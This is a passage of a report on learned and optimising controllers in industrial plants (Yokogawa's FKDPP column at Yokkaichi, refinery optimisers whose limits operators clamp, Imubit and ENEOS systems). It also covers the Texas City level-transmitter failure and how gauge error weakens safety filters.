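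Jim Gao, who helped create Google's system, now leads Phaidra, a company that sells learned controllers for cooling. Its *News & announcements* page lists pilots and partnerships up to September 2026, including one for data centres and district cooling in the United Arab Emirates. Phaidra (2026) describes its work on liquid cooling for AI computers, where thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. A conventional feedback loop reacts only after the coolant has warmed up, which makes it three to five minutes late. Phaidra's controller responds to changes in the computers' power consumption in under ten seconds. In tests at working sites, including some run by the cloud company CoreWeave, it reduced temperature overshoot by 75 to 80% compared with well-tuned conventional loops. CoreWeave is extending it across its liquid-cooled computers.

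Phaidra proposes to use this steadiness to run the coolant warmer, which saves chiller power and leaves more electricity for computing. At the warmer setting, however, the fallback controller may not be able to keep the coolant within its limit. Suppose the coolant must stay below 45 °C, and a sudden load pushes it 4 °C above its target under the conventional loop but only 1 °C under the learned controller. The conventional loop then needs a target below 41 °C, while the learned controller can run at almost 44 °C. If the learned controller fails at that temperature and the conventional loop takes over, the next surge takes the coolant to nearly 48 °C. In the Trane trials, the plant could return to the old rules at any moment because BCOOLER had kept it in conditions that those rules could handle. A site that uses the learned controller's extra precision to run warmer coolant keeps that safety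 only if the fallback also lowers the target or reduces the computing load before the next surge.

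## A distillation column run by reinforcement learning: ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi

At the Trane sites, BCOOLER chose targets such as a water temperature, and the chillers' own controls worked to reach them. A learned controller at a synthetic-rubber plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, instead sets two valves directly, which used to be an operator's job. Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of industrial control systems, developed the controller and tested it with the chemical company JSR, which owned the plant until April 2022. ENEOS Materials now owns the plant.

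### Two valves that operators set by hand

The valves belong to a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The column heats a mixture so that the substances with lower boiling points rise as vapour and the rest stays liquid. Butadiene and the substances mixed with it boil at similar temperatures, so the separation needs steady conditions, and swings in the liquid level can spoil the product. The column runs partly on waste heat and partly on steam, which costs money, so operators had to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. They adjusted the two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a September 2026 article that Yokogawa sponsored.

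Rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the air temperature. Staff had tried to automate the valves with the plant's feedback loops and with advanced process control, software that uses a mathematical model to choose setpoints for the loops, but neither worked well enough.

Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, told Control Global that the company did not want to replace automation that already worked. It looked for a process that still needed frequent manual work, had a clear objective and useful data, and offered a worthwhile gain. This choice limited the damage the project could do, since the rest of the plant kept its proven control loops. The column may not have needed reinforcement learning, however. A newly designed predictive controller might also have managed the two valves, and the companies have published no comparison with one.

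### An algorithm that learns from few trials

The controller uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The institute's researchers created an earlier version for robots with many joints. *Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming for Vinyl Acetate Monomer Plant Model Control* (2018) introduced the version for chemical plants and applied it to a model of a plant that makes an ingredient of glues and paints.

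Dynamic policy programming, the core of the method, changes the controller's behaviour gradually. Each update rewards better actions but penalises departures from the previous behaviour, which leads to the rule

new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η · v)

where v is the latest estimate of the action's value and η sets the speed of change. Suppose the controller is equally likely to open a valve further or leave it alone, and the latest trials make opening look better by 0.5. A method that simply took the best-looking action would now always open the valve. With η = 1, this rule raises the probability of opening from 50% to 62%. If the estimate was a fluke, later trials can correct it before the controller has changed much.

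The "kernel" is a measure of similarity that lets the software estimate the value of an unfamiliar situation from similar ones it has already encountered. "Factorial" means the software splits a combined action into parts. Ten valves with five possible settings each have almost 10 million combinations, but the software has only 50 settings to evaluate if it treats each valve separately. The saving matters less at Yokkaichi, where two such valves would have 25 combinations.

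Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process*, tested a close relative of the algorithm on a commercial simulator. It learned stable control without a model of the process and performed about as well as an advanced model-based controller. This suggests that the method helps more by saving engineers the work of building a control model than by controlling the plant better.

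Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, report in *Smart control, real impact* (2025) that FKDPP learned to control simulated processes in about 30 trials. They argue that industry needs fast learning because every trial on a real plant carries risk. At Yokkaichi, however, the controller learned in a simulator, where a bad trial wastes only computing time.

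Training also taught the controller about limits, but through penalties. Karthik Gopalakrishnan, a Yokogawa consultant, explained in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) that engineers define boundaries, and the software adds up a penalty as the controller moves away from the desired outcome. Luo and colleagues had rejected penalties because building managers could not decide how heavily to penalize breaches of 24 different limits. That is probably easier for one column with two valves, but the plant still needed other ways to stop a bad command.

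### From simulator to closed loop

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's economy ministry. In a joint announcement with JSR, Yokogawa (2022) says engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the controller on it. They then tested the controller against past operating data to see whether it was stable and how it would have responded to past problems. They repeated the check with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the controller's instructions. The engineers retrained the controller if they found its behaviour hard to explain or could not see a clear energy benefit.

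For the next six months, operators reviewed the controller's suggestions and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. One adjustment every 15 minutes would add up to about 17,000 over that period.

This stage tests more than the shadow mode that *LC-Opt* recommends for data centres, because the column responded to the suggestions that operators accepted, and its response could expose errors in the simulator. But the rejected suggestions, presumably the most worrying ones, had no effect on the column, and nobody would screen out similar commands once the loop closed. The number of rejections and the reasons for them would therefore help show how ready the controller was, but the companies' announcements do not include this information.

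The column's slow pace made this stage possible, because an operator has time to think about a valve that needs attention every 15 minutes. Phaidra's coolant controller reacts too fast for anyone to approve each command and type it in.

### The first 35 days and the years since

The controller ran the valves on its own for 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Control Global reports that operators never took over and that all the product met its specification.

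In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was using the valves in ways they had not thought of. The earlier review had sent hard-to-explain behaviour back to training, but some of what remained evidently still surprised the operators.

The controller stayed on, and the results were good. Operators could switch the AI off, but some felt they should ask first, so the lack of a manual takeover was partly due to the people who answered the phone as well as to the controller's performance. That delay may be harmless on a slow column with working interlocks, but it would be a serious weakness in a process where an operator had only a minute to act.

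After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for about a year. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40 °C between winter and summer, and the composition of the feed changed from day to day. Yokogawa (2023) reported stable levels and good product throughout, and announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. According to Sakura, by September 2026 the controller had been in use for more than four years, including regular shutdowns, without problems caused by the model.

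The company's accounts do not quite agree on whether the controller stayed unchanged. In its 2023 announcement, the company said the "same AI control model" could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown, and cited this as a sign of robustness. The later interview describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after the scheduled maintenance. The company may consider the revised version the same model. If so, the year of operation is good evidence that a controller can work when engineers maintain it, but weaker evidence that a trained controller can tolerate changes to the plant without revision.

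The best-known result is a 40% reduction in steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions, compared with manual control. A footnote in the 2023 announcement defines the baseline as the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, which may be less than the column's total steam use. If a column used 10 tonnes an hour, 4 of them to maintain the level, a 40% cut in that portion would save 1.6 tonnes, or 16% of the total. However, Donepudi and colleagues describe the 40% as a reduction in the column's steam consumption.

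The ENEOS figure comes from comparing the AI with earlier manual operation, whereas BCOOLER's came from alternating days. The companies did not explain in the announcements how they allowed for differences in weather, feed or production. A large saving is plausible because software can keep adjusting two valves together all day, whereas an operator has other work, but the exact percentage is less certain.

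### Simple limits and independent protection

Control Global describes three protections during closed-loop operation. Rule-based limits constrained the controller, the plant's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the AI and return to conventional operation. Sakura said "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa and JSR had also planned how to respond if the AI system malfunctioned.

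The companies have not published the rules, but their descriptions suggest simple bounds. A rule might, for example, keep a valve between 20 and 70% open and limit each move to 5 percentage points. Such an action constraint does not guarantee that the liquid level stays near its target. If the level starts at its target and a permitted valve position raises it by 1% of the target every ten minutes, it will be 5% too high after 50 minutes, even though every command was within the bounds.

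Plant staff say the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and they hope to reach 2%. They present the 5% as the model's operating range. In their accounts, the companies don't mention a barrier function or any other mathematical guarantee that the level will stay within that range. If the level moves too far, protection comes from an alarm, an operator or an interlock.

This makes the safety argument much simpler. The plant already needed protection against an operator who opened the wrong valve or reacted too late, and an interlock that stops the column when a level becomes dangerous works whether a person or software caused the problem. Nobody had to prove how the learned controller would behave in every situation. The argument assumes that the old protections also cover the new controller's mistakes, which may follow a different pattern, since software may repeat the same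 error every time certain conditions return, while a tired operator makes occasional errors. The announcements do not include counts of alarms and interlock trips before and after the handover, which would show whether the column now depends on them more often.

If the learned controller at Yokkaichi stops, a person has to go back to adjusting the valves every 15 minutes, because conventional software had never managed them. At the ETA factory and the Trane sites, conventional software took over. The companies list less manual work as a benefit, and ENEOS Materials' Masataka Masutani cites the retirement of experienced staff as a challenge for the industry. But operators who rarely set the valves will get less practice, and new ones may never have done the job for long. Unless the plant trains people for it, the fallback will probably get worse the longer the controller runs.

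### How much of this outsiders have checked

Nearly all the evidence comes from Yokogawa, the supplier, and its customer, ENEOS Materials. Yokogawa initially relied on its own survey to claim that this was the first AI to control a chemical plant directly. For the 2023 announcement, the research firm IoT Analytics searched public sources and supported a similar claim, that this was the first such AI to be formally adopted. The search did not assess how well the controller performed.

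A liaison council of three Japanese ministries (2021) included an operation-optimisation system from Yokogawa and JSR among seven worked examples of how to assess the reliability of AI in plants. The council published the examples in March 2021, ten months before the 35-day run, so they cannot confirm its results. The assessment was also not fully independent, because Masutani and Keiichiro Kobuchi, the Yokogawa manager who proposed the test, had both served on the committee that wrote the economy ministry's guidelines on AI reliability in plant safety.

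Yokogawa (2023) announced that FKDPP had won the Prime Minister's Prize at the Japan Industrial Technology Awards, and FKDPP also won an award from Chemical Processing in 2025. Neither award replaces a published audit of the column's data. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) cites the simulator study of the related algorithm, but that study supports only the method, not the figures from Yokkaichi.

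ENEOS Materials' continued use of the controller is good evidence that it is useful and reliable in ordinary conditions, and is more persuasive than the prizes. The company could have returned to manual operation at any time since 2022, and a controller that regularly spoiled product would have been expensive to keep. Continued use is much weaker evidence that the controller prevents rare accidents, because even a poorly protected plant may go four years without one.

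### Later installations

The method has since been applied to a larger and more hazardous process. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Such units use a liquid called amine to remove carbon dioxide and poisonous hydrogen sulphide from natural gas. As at Yokkaichi, engineers trained the controllers in a simulator, evaluated them, and connected them to a control system that kept the plant's safety functions. They extended control to the core of the unit in three phases.

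Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* reports early reductions of 10 to 15% in amine and steam use and about 5% in electricity use, with a detailed evaluation still under way. Using less amine is an improvement only if the treated gas stays clean enough, and the article gives no figures for gas quality. Gopalakrishnan also describes a trial at a Japanese craft brewery that cut fermentation from 336 hours to 240. ENEOS Materials wants to try the method on polymerisation, the reaction that turns butadiene into rubber, though its staff expect this to be difficult.

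Yokogawa has also changed how engineers prepare the controller. In the process Donepudi and colleagues describe, software learns the simulator from two years of plant records. This saves work, but it could bring back the problem that Luo and colleagues found at the Trane sites, where networks trained on a consistent controller's records learned to ignore its actions. Operators vary more than fixed rules do, which should help, but if they always responded to a disturbance in the same way, the records would not show the effect of any other response.

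In November 2026, Yokogawa began selling a version of its CENTUM control system with AI functions as standard (Yokogawa, 2026). Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an automated news summary, reports that the learned controller can now run as a block inside the same field controller as the ordinary feedback loops, and that operators monitor it the same way. Previously, the AI ran on a separate station and sent its commands to the control system over a data link. Moving it into the field controller removes that link as a point of failure and makes installation easier. However, a hardware fault could then stop the AI, the ordinary loops and any interlocks programmed in that controller together, so a plant that adopts this arrangement has more reason to keep its most important interlocks on separate equipment.

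## What operators do to the limits of refinery optimisers

The learned controller at Yokkaichi has been running for a little over four years. Refineries have used optimisers with explicit limits since around 1980, so they have a much longer record of what people do to such limits in daily use. These optimisers use model predictive control, and Lu (2014), in *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Control*, counted close to 10,000 such controllers in oil refining, paper-making and other industries.

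Most of these systems use fitted linear models, not modern machine learning. Engineers deliberately disturb the plant, for example by raising a steam flow slightly, record how temperatures and product qualities respond, and fit equations to the data. *Model Predictive Control in Industry* explains that engineers often describe each relationship with just three numbers: how far the output moves, how long it takes to start moving, and how quickly it gets there. Someone who is not a control specialist can judge whether those numbers are plausible, which is impossible with the weights of a neural network. Refineries therefore show how people treat limits on software that is comparatively easy to inspect.

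### What an operator can change

A refinery optimiser can move inputs, such as a steam flow setpoint, and must keep outputs, such as a temperature or a product's purity, within bounds. Each input and output has a high and a low limit. The limits on inputs are action constraints, and the limits on outputs are state constraints.

A refinery optimiser can have many limits. In *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers*, Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues describe the optimiser on the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in Canada, a unit that breaks heavy oil into lighter products with a hot powdered catalyst. The optimiser has 64 outputs, and 44 inputs and measured disturbances. It first calculates the most profitable steady condition that satisfies the limits, then plans a series of moves towards it. It never breaks a limit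 on an input. If it cannot satisfy all the output limits at once, it drops them one by one, starting with the one engineers ranked least important.

Operators can usually change the limits, drop less critical variables from the calculation, or switch the optimiser off. Drawing on 39 years in industry, Boder reports in *Switching off* that most plants give operators as much of this freedom as possible. A few lock most of the limits and leave operators only the on/off switch and a handful of essential settings.

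People also use the limits to steer production. PTQ (2022), a refining magazine, describes a cracker where planners set a weekly feed target that slowly moved an upper limit in the optimiser. Engineers and operators then adjusted the bounds on the reaction temperature by hand. A changed limit may therefore reflect a production decision, a precaution or a setting left over from last month, and the number alone does not show which.

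### Narrowing the limits

A refinery once asked Boder to look at a catalytic cracker's large optimiser, which operators had long since switched off. Over the years, they had moved most of the high and low limits on its inputs and outputs closer together, until it could adjust almost nothing. Engineers call this clamping, and Boder says it is the most common problem he has seen with such controllers.

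Suppose the designers of a distillation column let the optimiser set the temperature at the top anywhere from 100 to 120 °C and the flow of heating fluid at the bottom from 40 to 60 tonnes an hour. An operator narrows these ranges to 107–113 °C and 47–53 tonnes an hour. Each input keeps 30% of its range, but the optimiser can use only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the original combinations of settings. Narrowing five inputs this way would leave about 0.24%.

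Narrowing the ranges usually reduces profit less than it reduces area. If profit rises by $10 an hour for each extra degree and each extra tonne, moving from the middle of the original ranges to their best corner adds $200 an hour. Moving to the best corner of the narrowed ranges adds $60, or 30% of that gain. If the operator had instead narrowed the ranges around the best corner, the plant would lose no profit until a change in the weather or the feed moved the best point elsewhere.

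Narrowing an action constraint can also make a plant less safe by causing the breach of a state constraint, because the optimiser needs room to adjust the inputs to keep the outputs within their limits. If a change in the feed requires the top of the column to be 5 °C hotter and the operator's limit allows only 3 °C, the optimiser keeps to the temperature limit and the product purity goes out of bounds.

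An incident at Burnaby shows how much can depend on whether an input is free to move. The temperature in the riser, the pipe where oil meets hot catalyst, dropped repeatedly over about 14 hours, which looked like a fault. Elnawawi and colleagues traced the drops to a safety limit on the pressure difference across the valve that feeds catalyst into the riser. If that difference falls too low, oil can flow backwards into the vessel where air burns deposits off the catalyst, and may explode. An upset had made the pressure difference harder to maintain, and one of the three inputs that could raise it had reached its upper limit. That left the riser temperature and the feed rate, and the optimiser lowered the temperature because its designers had set it to prefer that to changing the feed rate.

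An operator who saw only the falling temperature might well have raised its lower limit. The optimiser would then have had to cut the feed. If someone had clamped the feed as well, the optimiser could not have kept the pressure difference within its limits, and the plant would have depended on its operators and interlocks.

Operators sometimes tighten a limit for a good reason and leave it tight after the reason has gone. *The MPC elucidator* (Guerlain, Jamieson and colleagues, 2002), as cited by Elnawawi and colleagues, reports that people tighten limits because of a faulty instrument or a local operating problem. Conditions may take days or weeks to return to normal, and by then nobody may remember to restore the limit.

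In *Steady-State Optimality Analysis of MPC Controllers*, Vargan, Puk and colleagues (2024) measured such changes on one column at the Slovnaft refinery in Bratislava, using 48 hours of data. They compared the design value of each of 58 limits with the value in use. In the hour they analysed most closely, seven limits were restricting the optimiser. Four still had their design values. Operators had tightened the other three slightly, for example lowering one upper limit from 326 to 316 and another from 369 to 368. Operators restored one of the three after 12 hours, and Vargan and colleagues recommended examining the other two more closely.

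To calculate the cost of each change, they solved the optimisation with the operator's limit and again with the design value, and took the difference. The refinery now uses this procedure to give engineers a ranked list of limits to restore. The list shows what each changed limit costs if the optimiser's model is right, but does not account for why the operator changed it.

### How often operators switch the optimiser off

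The most specific figures are about twenty years old. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* cites a Shell survey that found advanced controllers were on 86% of the time on average, and a study of ethylene plants by the consultancy Solomon that found 77%. At 77%, a controller is off 84 days a year. The article gives no sample size for either figure.

These percentages probably overstate how much the controllers were doing, since a controller with clamped limits still counts as on. Oil & Gas Journal also reports that predictive controllers and similar optimisers commonly lose half their original value within three years. According to the same article, 25% of applications fail within months, another 40% fail within about three years, 25% continue with reduced benefits, and 10% improve.

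A 65% failure rate is hard to reconcile with controllers being on about 80% of the time, unless "fail" includes controllers that are on but achieve little, or the surveys left out abandoned ones. The article gives no method for counting the failures. It also recommends monitoring software, and the 10% of controllers that improve are the ones with online monitoring, so the split may be closer to a consultant's rule of thumb than to a measurement.

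Later evidence suggests the problem has continued but does not give a better estimate of its size. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in which 33% of Japanese users of predictive control said that dealing with declining performance was a major problem, but they do not give the number of respondents. *The MPC elucidator* was an attempt to make these controllers easier for operators to understand. Two decades later, Elnawawi and colleagues found that many of the difficulties it described remained in commercial products.

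Most of this literature consists of practitioners' reports, often from people who sell or maintain the controllers. Suppliers, refiners and independent consultants all describe clamping and switching off, which is good evidence that both are common, but the reports are not enough to estimate precisely how common they are today.

### Why operators intervene

Sometimes the optimiser really is working badly because the plant has changed since engineers fitted the model. Boder adds that the model may have been wrong from the start, for instance because errors in the flow meters made it predict more material leaving a unit than entering it. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) proposes software that monitors for declining performance, adjusts the controller first, and refits the model only if that is not enough.

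The controller's correct moves can also look wrong to operators. Forbes and colleagues give the example of a paper machine with two moisture targets and two steam pressures to control them. After a disturbance, one steam pressure reaches its limit, and the moisture it controls stays off target. Two separate feedback loops would bring the other moisture back to its target and stop there. The predictive controller instead pushes that moisture past its target, because this brings the first moisture closer to its own target. An operator used to separate loops may think the controller has overreacted. With a hundred variables, such trade-offs are much harder to follow.

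Forbes and colleagues describe two ways operators lose confidence in a controller. Some turn it off whenever they do not understand a move, and may leave it off for the rest of the shift. Others hand it all responsibility and then blame it for every problem in the plant. The reasons Boder gives are often more mundane. An operator may have missed the training day or may enjoy running the unit by hand. Operators also tend to switch off a whole controller when one part works badly, so a large controller spends more time off than several small ones would.

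*Plant + Control System + Human* (Krebsbach and Musliner, 2003) found that refinery staff typically turned the optimiser off in abnormal situations, because it was either fully in charge of its part of the plant or not involved at all. The finding draws on visits to more than five refineries and more than a week of formal observation. Until it was turned off, the optimiser had been holding the plant near several limits at once to maximise profit. When one of its assumptions failed, conditions could deteriorate quickly, and the operator took over with little room for error. Phaidra's fallback controller could likewise have little room for error when it takes over in a data centre with warmer coolant.

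Operators have a sensible reason to keep limits tight. A plant that runs further from its limits earns less, but whoever has to take over has more time to act. The optimiser's profit calculation doesn't include the value of that time.

### Neural networks in the same position

Refineries have begun to use neural networks for this job, and much of what the suppliers report concerns the same human behaviour. *Plantwide AI optimisation and beyond* (Legrande and McCloud, 2025) describes controllers at Big West Oil, a Utah refinery that processes 36,000 barrels a day. Legrande works for the refinery and McCloud for Imubit, which supplies the controllers, so the results are the companies' own claims.

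Imubit trains a neural network on a plant's records to imitate one of its units. It then uses reinforcement learning to train a second network to control the simulated unit, over hundreds of thousands of runs. In the plant, the second network sends its decisions to the existing control system and must stay within constraints that the users set.

The refinery first used the new controller on a column that separates butane and other light material from petrol. The column was too small for its job and often flooded, so operators ran it cautiously. Legrande and McCloud report that the controller raised throughput by 2%. The refinery chose this column partly because the operators, who could turn the controller off, could easily follow what it was doing.

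In the second application, operators had added a margin themselves. Diesel has to meet a minimum flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite. Operators kept the flash point 5 to 10 °F (3 to 6 °C) above the minimum because the column often flooded and they did not fully trust the measurements. To do this, they removed more light material than necessary, which left less diesel to sell. The project added a model that estimates the flash point continuously, and Legrande and McCloud report that operators gradually cut the margin by 4 to 5 °F.

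Past clamping can also harm this kind of controller, because its network learns from the plant's records. Legrande and McCloud warn that these records may vary too little to show what each action does, a problem Luo and colleagues met at the Trane sites. If operators clamped an input for years, restoring the original, wider limits would let the network act where its predictions are weakest.

Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* claims that more than 100 learned controllers are operating worldwide, in refining and other industries. It also claims a gain of $0.25 a barrel in refining, which would be $9,000 a day at a refinery the size of Big West. The company had earlier advertised $0.30 to $0.50 a barrel, according to Intelligent CIO's *Imubit launches Optimizing Brain Solution*. Neither claim comes with a baseline or a method, so the lower figure may reflect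 more plants, different prices or a different calculation.

Operators can take over from Imubit's controllers at any time. Imubit says they can also change the constraints and the size of the controller's moves, but engineers set the range within which operators can move each constraint. This is a compromise between the open and locked arrangements that Boder describes, though clamping is still possible if the engineers' range is wide.

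In Japan, the refiner ENEOS and the AI company Preferred Networks have automated a much larger unit, the crude oil distillation unit at ENEOS's Kawasaki refinery. According to ENEOS (2024), an AI system has run the unit since January 2024, using up to 930 sensors, monitoring 24 key quantities and adjusting 13 valves at once. ENEOS (2023) had already reported that a similar system was running continuously on a butadiene unit at Kawasaki, which is separate from the column at Yokkaichi. The company claims that both systems are more stable and efficient than manual operation, and ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists both as in regular use. ENEOS does not say in its announcements which limits operators can change or how often they intervene.

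### Erosion or correction

One reading of this record is that engineers carefully worked out how far each variable could safely move, and operators then narrowed the limits out of habit or distrust, or forgot to restore them. The cracker that Boder inspected fits this reading, because its operators did not realise that their own changes had disabled the optimiser. Operators' judgement can also be plainly wrong. Krebsbach and Musliner saw operators disregard written procedures, for example by closing a valve in two large steps when the instructions called for small ones over half an hour. This could upset the plant for hours, and the operator might never learn the cause.

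Alternatively, operators may be correcting the constraints with knowledge that the designers lacked. Boder lists a missing constraint among the main reasons for switching the system off. Digital Refining reports a more general argument, associated with a 2010 article by Kern, that engineers, planners and operators do the real optimisation by working out together a nearly optimal way to run the plant. On this view, the clamped limits reflect their conclusions, and the control system only has to hold the plant at that operating point.

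Krebsbach and Musliner found a case, involving an ordinary feedback loop rather than an optimiser, in which the correction was official policy. The loop responded to a falling riser temperature by adding hot catalyst, which works when the air supply is normal. If a blower failed and half the air was lost, the temperature also fell, but adding catalyst made things worse. The refinery's written procedure told operators to enter an abnormally low temperature setpoint so that the loop would not add more. Someone comparing that setpoint with the design value would have counted a deviation, although the operator had acted correctly.

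Lost profit does not show whether a limit is a forgotten clamp or a well-judged margin, because an optimiser whose model leaves out the reason for the margin calculates a loss for both. As with the edited limits in the Trane trials, telling them apart takes a log of every change and its reason. In a refinery, the log should also show the crew on shift and the state of the plant. If a limit returns to its earlier value when the stated problem ends, as one did at Slovnaft after 12 hours, the change was probably a deliberate response. If only one crew uses a limit, habit or training is a likely explanation, but if several crews arrive at it independently, they may all have noticed something about the plant.

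It would also help to remove the operators' stated reason for a limit and see whether they move it. Big West nearly did this with its diesel. Operators had attributed part of their margin to uncertain measurements, and they gave up roughly half of that margin or more when they got a better estimate of the flash point. That suggests the margin had been a reasonable allowance for poor information, but the new controller also made the column steadier, so the better estimate may not explain the whole reduction.

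A refinery could alternate weekly between the operators' and the designers' values for limits that affect only cost or product quality, much as the Trane trials alternated controllers. If the designers' limits led to more alarms, more spoiled product or the optimiser being switched off more often, the operators probably knew something that was missing from the model.

Nobody should run that experiment on a safety limit. Vargan and colleagues note that operators sometimes loosen limits too, and these changes need separate treatment. A loosened limit lets the plant run in conditions that its designers excluded, yet it can only look neutral or profitable in the optimiser's profit calculations. A refinery that reviews limits in order of lost profit would therefore never reach it. Loosening a limit should require an engineer's approval beforehand, and the plant also needs an interlock that the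 operator cannot adjust from the same screen.

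## When the measurement behind a limit is wrong: the Texas City refinery

A limit can also fail when nobody has changed it, because software and operators compare it with a measurement that may be wrong. The plant can then be far outside the limit while the screen shows it inside. This happened at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, shortly before an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. People ran the unit with ordinary feedback loops and alarms, without a learned controller.

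### A tower that filled while its reading fell

The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) reconstructs the day's events from computer records, instrument tests and 370 interviews. It describes the start-up, after maintenance, of a distillation tower 170 feet (52 m) tall. The tower's level transmitter had a span of only 1.5 m, all of it in the lowest 2.7 m of the tower. One alarm would sound at 72% of that span. An independently wired switch should have triggered a second alarm at about 78%.

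The written procedure was to fill the tower to a reading of 50% and let an automatic valve hold it there. The night shift filled it to a reading of 99%. The first alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m. and stayed on until the accident, but the second never sounded. The liquid level was actually about 4 m, already above the transmitter's range.

The day shift resumed filling at 9:51 a.m. with the outlet valve closed, because operators had misunderstood one another about which products could go to storage. About 20,000 barrels a day flowed in, and for three hours almost nothing flowed out. CSB later calculated the true levels:

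| Time | Reading | Level according to the reading | True level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 m | 20 m |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 m | 30 m |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 m | 43 m |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 m | 48 m |

The operator at the control board expected the level to drop as the tower warmed up, and took the fact that the second alarm had not sounded as confirmation. At 12:42 p.m. the operator began to open the outlet valve for other reasons. This initially made things worse, because the hot liquid leaving the tower passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed. The tower's contents neared boiling, expanded and spilled into the pipe at the top.

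Relief valves then opened for six minutes and sent the liquid to a drum, and it shot out of the drum's open vent stack. Vapour from the liquid ignited at 1:20 p.m., probably from an idling diesel truck. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or near trailers close to the drum.

The displayed level never fell below 78% during the day's filling, above the formal alarm limit of 72%. But the operator relied on an informal limit, believing the tower was safe as long as the reading stayed within the transmitter's range, which it did all morning.

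### Why the reading fell

The transmitter measured the upward force of the liquid on a submerged body. Once liquid covers the body completely, the force depends on the liquid's density and no longer on its level. CSB's tests showed that the covered transmitter would read 100% in a liquid 0.705 times as dense as water. The liquid at the bottom of the tower had reached about 300 °F (149 °C), which lowered its relative density to about 0.55, and

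0.55 / 0.705 = 78%

which was the reading at 1:04 p.m. As the furnace heated the tower, the reading fell even though the level was rising.

The transmitter's data sheet dated from 1975, when the tower was used for a different process, and technicians did not normally receive the data sheets. Because the calibration was wrong, the transmitter showed a plausible level. With the right calibration, it still could not have measured 48 m, but it would have stayed at the top of its scale, and an operator might have recognised that reading as out of range.

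In its own investigation, BP stressed that staff had not followed procedures, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). BP was probably right on that narrow point, because even the faulty reading was well above 50%, so an automatic valve with that target would have opened.

But operators had long since stopped following the procedure when they started the unit. CSB examined 19 start-ups over five years, including the last one, and in 15 of them the liquid rose above the transmitter's range. Operators kept the level high because a low level could damage the furnace, and the procedure did not explain how to handle the large swings in level they regularly saw. The high-level alarm had been active for more than 50 hours in total, so operators were used to it during start-ups. BP had not investigated any of the earlier cases. CSB traced this to management problems, including budget cuts and poor maintenance,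 which explain more than one crew's mistakes do.

### A gauge that reads 0.3 m low

A small, constant error is easier to analyse. Suppose the gauge on the tank with the 4 m limit reads 0.3 m low. With the same safety filter as before, the highest permitted inflow is

1 + 0.4 × (4 − reading) m³/min

When the true level is 4 m, the gauge reads 3.7 m, so the filter still allows an inflow of 1.12 m³ a minute. The outflow is 1 m³ a minute, so the tank keeps filling. The permitted inflow drops to 1 m³ a minute only when the gauge reads 4 m, at a true level of 4.3 m. If the learned controller always uses the maximum permitted inflow, the true level approaches 4.3 m, which is over the limit by the 0.3 m gauge error. The filter logs no violation because the gauge never reads above 4 m.

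Lowering the filter's limit to 3.7 m restores safety. The price, if the gauge is in fact accurate, is 0.6 m³ of unused storage.

*Development of FDD-ON* (2026), which defines a vocabulary of faults in building systems, separates such a bias, which is persistent, from drift, which grows gradually. If the gauge drifts downwards by 1 cm a week from a perfect calibration, a 0.3 m margin lasts 30 weeks. More generally, the longest safe interval between calibrations is

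(margin − error left after calibration) / drift per week

If technicians can calibrate the gauge only to within 5 cm, the interval shrinks to 25 weeks. Calibrating once a year would require a margin of 57 cm. The maintenance schedule is therefore part of the constraint, so postponing a calibration can remove the plant's protection even if nobody changes the software.

The calculation assumes that the drift rate is known and steady. At Texas City, the error grew from about 1.3 m when the night shift stopped filling to nearly 46 m by 1:04 p.m. No practical fixed margin would have covered that. A bound on the error also has to hold in unusual conditions, including when the measured quantity is outside the instrument's range.

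### Barrier functions that allow for measurement error

A filter can also adjust its margin as it runs. If the gauge may be wrong by up to e, the filter assumes the worst case and allows an inflow of at most

1 + 0.4 × (4 − reading − e) m³/min

Fixing e at 0.3 m is the same as lowering the limit to 3.7 m. The software could instead set e to 5 cm after each calibration and add 1 cm a week, so that the tank loses usable storage only as the gauge becomes less reliable.

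In *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021) developed an early version of this idea for machines with more complicated motion and tested it on a Segway that estimated its state with a stereo camera. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the guarantee for this type of barrier function requires a known bound on the error.

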